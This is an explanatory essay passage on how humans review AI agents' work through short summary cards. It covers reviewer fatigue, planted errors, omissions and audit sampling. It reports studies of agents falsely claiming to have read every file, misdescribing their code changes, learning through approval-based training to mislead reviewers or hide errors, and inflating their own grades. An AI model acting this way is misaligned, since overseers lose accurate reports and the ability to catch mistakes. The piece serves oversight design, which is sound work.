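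The paper also recommends breaks and rotating people between tasks, which cost money. If each of the travel company's 10 reviewers took a ten-minute break every hour, the company would need 12 to do the same work. But the paper argues that better tools can't replace these measures, because no interface alone can fully solve the fatigue of a long session.

### Questions that need an answer

A button marked "Approve" lets the teacher accept the ticket card without thinking about residency. The card could instead ask, "How many of the 50 pupils live outside the state?" and accept only a number. She may still type 0 out of habit, but she has to read the question first. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar prompts for high-stakes moments, such as asking what assumption an approval depends on. They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, to reduce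 anchoring.

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict version of this idea on consent forms. The researchers asked 293 parents of young children to read a learning website's privacy policy in one of six formats. The parents then answered six questions from memory and passed if they got at least five right.

Even with the most successful format, only 41.7% of parents passed on their first attempt. That format added a slideshow after the policy, with key points as questions and answers and a minimum of five seconds per slide. The next best format highlighted the key terms and split the policy into six pages, also with a five-second minimum, and 30.6% passed. The test was harder than reviewing a card in one respect, because parents couldn't look back at the policy during the quiz.

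In three of the formats, parents could agree to the policy whatever their quiz score. Of those who failed, 97.3% agreed, even though they had just seen which answers they got wrong. In the other three, parents who failed had to review the policy and retake the quiz, and could agree only if they passed. Of those who retook it, 64.9% improved their score. They knew which questions they had missed, so some of the improvement may have come from guessing differently.

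A quiz is therefore a weak safeguard if its answer has no effect on the decision. On the ticket card, the number the teacher enters should change the booking. If she enters 3, the agent should buy three tickets at the higher rate.

Simply making people wait seems less promising. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay among the measures that failed to eliminate missed rare targets. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures that forced people to think, such as making them wait for the AI's explanation, reduced acceptance of wrong AI predictions but also of right ones. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose by user satisfaction would probably remove those versions.

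### Planted errors

A company can also add deliberate errors to the work its reviewers check. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such planted items help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a rare T among Ls. Adding 50 displays with a known target to 250 ordinary ones helped the students find more real targets, with no significant rise in false alarms. In their eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

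Planting targets only helped people find more targets of the same kind. In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. Their eye movements suggest that they looked first at letters resembling the common planted target, rather than inspecting more letters. If a company planted only price errors in trip plans, its reviewers might get better at finding wrong prices but not at noticing a staircase.

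Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that helped was showing short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which closely resembles planting errors, but it also raised false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

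Planted errors may be more valuable for measuring how carefully reviewers work. They can help show whether a reviewer who rejects 3% of requests is careful or careless, which an approval rate cannot. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed planted errors to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers might also set targets for catching planted errors, which would encourage reviewers to look for those and neglect real ones.

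To estimate how often a reviewer notices errors to within ten percentage points, a company needs to plant about 80 errors if the true rate is about 70%. If it alters one plan in 50, the reviewer has to check 4,000 plans, which takes about 42 working days at 5 minutes each. A team of ten could produce a combined estimate in just over four days, but this wouldn't identify a weak reviewer. The company also has to keep altered plans from ever reaching customers. This kind of test isn't practical for a teacher who plans one trip a year.

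### What friction costs

Questions, delays and planted errors all take time, which the cards were meant to save. If a question that needs a real answer takes 30 seconds, adding one to each of the teacher's five cards would increase her review from 5 minutes to 7.5. The same increase for each of the travel company's 1,000 daily plans would add about 42 hours of work a day, so the company would need five more reviewers on top of its current 10.

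Asking a question on only one card in each plan takes much less reviewer time. It adds about 8 hours a day, or one reviewer, and the question is less likely to become routine.

The teacher's question costs 50 cents of her time. Suppose it raises her chance of noticing an error on a card from 70% to 90%, and one such card in 25 is wrong. If a missed error costs $1,000, the question prevents an average loss of $8 per card, far more than it costs. If a missed error costs $80, the question prevents an average loss of 64 cents, slightly more than it costs. At $20, it prevents only 16 cents, so a plain card is better.

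The ticket card only narrowly passes this test at $80. The case for asking a question is much stronger before an agent pays a non-refundable deposit or, if the extractor has made a card for the staircase, before it takes a class up a steep one.

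## When the choice that matters gets no card

The trip plan has no staircase card because the extractor ranked the tour sixth and made cards for only the top five choices. A question on that card could have reminded the teacher of the pupil who uses a wheelchair.

That omission by the extractor was accidental. Choices can also go missing because developers have trained a model to earn approval from people who see only the cards. The teacher can't tell which happened, because the card is missing either way.

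### What summaries leave out

Some of the best measurements come from medicine, where hospitals already use language models to condense patient records. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from 10 physicians on 147 AI summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and false information 5 times. One summary left out that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it condensed. The tool used an early version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, so newer tools may omit less. Physicians also criticised some summaries in the comments after rating them positively, so the ratings alone would have hidden some problems.

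*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. It cites figures showing that the software omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript and invented 1.47% of the sentences in the note. About 17% of the omissions and 44% of the inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Serious omissions therefore affect about 0.6% of transcript sentences, and serious inventions about 0.6% of note sentences. A transcript usually has more sentences than the note, so there are probably more serious omissions than serious inventions.

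People leave things out too, and in direct comparisons that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians omitted more than AI did, though AI added more irrelevant or invented detail. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary higher in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it had not left out important information.

The more a summary shortens a text, the more likely it is to leave out something important. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise five kinds of medical text, then used a stronger model to identify important sentences the summaries missed. Summaries of radiology reports were about 60% as long as the originals, and 9% of the original sentences were important but missing. For hospital discharge records, where the summaries were a tenth as long, the figure was 61%. No summary that short could have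 covered all of those sentences, so the stronger model's standard for "important" was loose. But the trip plan's cards are only a fifteenth as long as the plan, so an extractor has to be even more selective than the model that summarised the discharge records.

### Losing a qualification

A card can mention the right subject but omit the choice that matters, as the ticket card would without the word "resident".

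*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. One original text reported that two specific doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were already receiving certain treatments. One model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

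For three of the newer models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B), broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the original texts. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

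These results are for models from 2025 and earlier, and the definition of a broad conclusion was strict. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counted, even where the evidence might justify it. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (2026), found that language models rated broad scientific claims more highly than either laypeople or experts did, which may be one reason they drop the qualifications.

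### Why omissions are hard to find

A reviewer can check a false statement against its source, but to notice an omission she has to know what should have been there. Software also has trouble detecting omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested whether a summary depends on a particular fact by changing that fact in the source. After correction for the effect of rewording alone, its method could tell an omitted fact from an included one only 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

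Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews, comparing a summary with its source and highlighting anything important that was missing. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. When software flagged likely omissions, the software and clinicians together caught 79.0% in about the same time. The clinicians' own share rose to 60.3%, though this increase could be due to chance. A language model determined what counted as an omission, so the clinicians may have considered some of the "missed" ones unimportant. Even so, they missed many omissions despite being specialists who had the source in front of them and had been told to look for gaps.

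Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a detector to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in a summary. They used records of 5,000 hospital stays, with summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. For a new AI summary, the detector picks the 100 sentences from the notes most likely to belong in it, and a language model checks which of them the summary doesn't cover.

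Two clinicians reviewed the detector's ten top candidates for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that asked a language model which sentences were important. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.8 for the detector and 0.7 for the other method. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. Lin and colleagues don't know how many omissions the detector missed, because finding out would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per stay.

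The travel company could train an extractor in the same way on old trip plans written by teachers. It might learn that teachers usually mention stairs, but it would also learn to leave out whatever they tended to forget.

A stronger guarantee would take more reading. Bedi and colleagues' system can limit the average share of omissions it misses. To keep that share to 15%, it had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences for the three kinds of long document. For the trip plan, that would mean reading about 1,900 to 2,200 of the 3,000 words, so the cards would save little time.

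### When the agent's own report is incomplete

An extractor can't find a choice that is missing from everything it reads. In an example from *CONTRA* (2026), a developer asks an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a library for fetching web pages. The agent replies that it has included Brotli where available and updated the documentation. The reply leaves out how the change works with different versions of other software and whether other programmers may rely on a name the agent added. A tool that examines the code change lists five decisions for the developer to review.

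*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' descriptions of 23,247 code changes with the code. Software found a serious mismatch in 1.7% of them, but it had caught only 55% of the mismatches in a test sample, so the true rate may be higher. Among 432 descriptions that were at least partly inconsistent with the code, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made, and 22.0% left out significant changes it had made.

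Mismatches were far more common when Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and report how they had done it. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In about half of these incomplete reviews, it falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another quarter it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

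An extractor that read only the final report would turn that claim into a reassuring card. If it also had the record of the agent's actions, it could count the files the agent opened and put "Opened 31 of 40 files" on the card instead.

### Rewarding an agent for its cards

Developers could use reviewers' decisions about cards to train an agent. The agent would then get more approvals either if its work improved or if its mistakes stopped appearing on cards. Suppose the travel company's reviewers read only the cards, notice 70% of the wrong choices shown there, and never reject a good plan. The table compares two ways of raising the approval rate.

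| | Plans with a wrong choice | Coverage | Plans approved, per 1,000 | Wrong plans approved, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 888 | 88 |
| Better work | 10% | 80% | 944 | 44 |
| Worse cards | 20% | 40% | 944 | 144 |

Halving the number of wrong plans raises approvals by the same amount as halving the coverage. Training on approvals would reward the two changes equally, and halving the coverage may be easier to learn. Training strengthens whatever earned approval, so the agent could learn this without intending to deceive anyone.

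*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically for evaluators who see only part of an agent's work. In one example, an agent installs software while the evaluator sees only a log of the output. Training can lead the agent to hide error messages, so that the evaluator thinks the work went better than it did. It can also lead the agent to do worse work to look good, such as by producing extra output. An agent trained on cards might likewise focus on the five choices it expects reviewers to see and neglect the rest of the plan.

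### What training on approval did in an experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this risk in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by asking people to judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained on a reward based on human approval. In the reading task, 35 reviewers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The model had picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

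| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first row shows an increase of 24.1 percentage points and the last shows one of 18.3. Training barely increased the share of correct answers. On the programming task, reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't simply stopped trying.

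The model fooled people by doing well on the small part of its work that they looked at, and cards carry a similar risk. In a pilot, reviewers had written only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test that reviewers wrote for them. They were also harder to read, so reviewers relied even more on the tests.

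Nobody in this experiment used cards. All reviewers had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. The models were also small by current standards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people much less often. This fix works only where someone knows the right answer.

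No direct replication seems to have appeared, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern. After a model was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating. On a marketplace test set, the model also made more unverified claims and "paltered" more, misleading people with true statements. A card that gives the correct resident price but omits that other pupils pay more could mislead the teacher in this way.

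### Favourable wording and expert readers

Medical researchers have written flattering summaries of their own work for much longer than AI agents have. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, a 2014 randomised trial by Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, tested how such summaries affect doctors. The researchers selected cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstracts ended with a favourable conclusion. They rewrote these abstracts to remove the favourable slant, or "spin".

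According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, 300 clinicians with experience of running, publishing or reviewing trials took part, and half read each version. Those who read the original abstracts rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a ten-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be very small. They also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so they may have suspected a problem even though they rated the treatment more highly.

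The effect was larger among patients and carers. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) later showed them news stories about drug studies, with and without spin, in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. Spin raised their ratings of the treatment's benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points out of 10. There is little other evidence on how spin affects readers. Only two of the 35 reports in the systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* examined this.

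Abstracts and news stories, like cards, are short texts that people often read instead of the original. If trial specialists respond to a favourable conclusion, a teacher probably will too. An extractor should therefore put an unfavourable fact in the card's main statement, not only behind a link.

### Keeping the extractor separate

The simplest safeguard is to have one model do the work and another write the cards. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives an extreme example of what can happen otherwise. A small model graded its own summaries. When its grades set its reward, it learned to give itself nearly perfect marks, while its accuracy stayed at about 5%, compared with about 20% with an outside evaluator. When the model graded itself but the grades did not affect its reward, it was overconfident but did not inflate its grades further.

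Using a separate extractor stops the agent from controlling the cards directly, but the agent can still influence them through its writing. If plans that mention the "standard school rate" get approved more often than plans that mention the "state-resident rate", training will favour the vaguer wording, and the extractor may then overlook the choice. The agent and the extractor may also share blind spots, as AI checkers do.

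Developers can reduce this risk by giving the extractor the action record and training it to find known choices, not to get plans approved by reviewers. They can also keep a second extractor out of training and compare what the two find. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, proposes a similar comparison between the monitor used in training and an independent one. If the second extractor begins to find many choices that the first misses, the agent may have learned to write in a way that hides choices from the first.

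### Fields that must be filled

Required fields helped readers of privacy policies, and they also help reviewers find omissions. When a field is required, an extractor must give the fact, mark it unknown, or state something false. A reviewer can see which fields are marked unknown and check the others against the aquarium's page.

But Smyth and colleagues' results show why someone has to make that comparison. They asked the agents to describe how they carried out their reviews, which is much like giving them a required field, and many agents answered with a false claim. Software should fill in fields from the action record wherever possible. Even so, a tour card with fields for price, stairs and length could leave out a dark tunnel that might matter to a frightened child, and a tour without a card has no fields to fill in.

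### Reading a random sample in full

Someone has to read some of the full texts to find out what the cards miss. The travel company could pick finished plans at random and have an auditor list each plan's wrong choices before seeing its cards. Any wrong choice on the list that has no card counts as a miss.

Suppose the auditor reads 100 plans and finds no misses. The true rate may not be zero, but it is unlikely to be high. If 3% of all plans contained a miss, the chance of picking 100 plans without one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. More generally, after n audits without a miss:

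**upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For 100 audits, this gives 2.95%. Dividing 3 by the number of audits gives a quick approximation. If the auditor finds one miss in 100 plans, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

This calculation assumes that an auditor who reads the full text finds every miss. But the teacher in the earlier example catches only 60% of wrong choices in the full text, and the clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study found about half of the omissions. If an auditor finds a share s of the misses, the limit is 1/s times as high.

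| Share of misses the auditor finds | Limit after 100 audits with none found | Audits with none found needed for a 3% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 99 |
| 60% | 4.9% | 165 |
| 50% | 5.9% | 199 |

The company can estimate this share by planting errors in some of the audited plans or by having two people read the same plans. But two readers may overlook the same things, and training the agent can make its errors harder for everyone to see. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's work may be misled too. Auditors therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers and access to sources the agent did not choose.

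The 3% limit applies to the share of all plans that contain a miss, so it doesn't measure coverage. Most plans have no wrong choice to miss. If one plan in five has a wrong choice, 100 plans contain about 20. Even if all 20 have cards and the auditor overlooks nothing, the company can be 95% confident only that coverage is above 86%. If one plan in twenty has a wrong choice, 100 plans contain only about five, and that lower bound falls to 55%. As agents make fewer wrong choices, the same number of audits therefore provides less evidence about the extractor.

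A random sample can miss rare problems. If one plan in 200 has a dangerous activity without a card, there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 100 plans will include no such plan. The company could audit a larger share of plans with physical activities, as long as it adjusts for the oversampling when it calculates the overall rate. It should also start a new count whenever it changes the agent or the extractor. Bedi and colleagues found that their settings worked less reliably on other kinds of documents.

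### What audits cost, and what they deter

Auditing 5% of plans at 21 minutes each adds 1.05 minutes per plan, so the average review time rises from 5 minutes to about 6. At 1,000 plans a day, the company would audit 50, which takes 17.5 hours, or about two more reviewers. It would reach 100 audits in two days. This takes much less time than reading every plan in full, but the added time would be greater if audits took longer than the usual 21 minutes.

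Audits at this rate are better at measuring omissions than at deterring them. The reviewer notices an agent's wrong choice 70% of the time when it appears on a card, but a wrong choice left off the cards is discovered only if the plan is sampled and the auditor catches the error, which happens in 3% of cases (5% × 60%). To remove the incentive to hide mistakes, training would have to penalize a hidden mistake, when caught, about 23 times as heavily as a visible one. With a penalty that large, the agent might report every trivial choice to be safe, and the reviewer would again have to read a long document.

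Hochberg's mathematical model suggests rewarding honest reports of problems and checking a share of them, which is another option. An agent could earn credit for reporting that it doesn't know where the pupils live, if neither the request nor the school's files contain the answer.

The teacher can't audit 100 of her own plans, but the company that sells her the agent could audit plans and publish the results. It would need to report how many plans it has audited since the last update, how many misses the auditors found, and what share of planted errors they caught. She could then work out an upper limit on how often the extractor she is using misses a choice. That limit would describe an average school, so it may not hold for hers, where one pupil can't climb the stairs.
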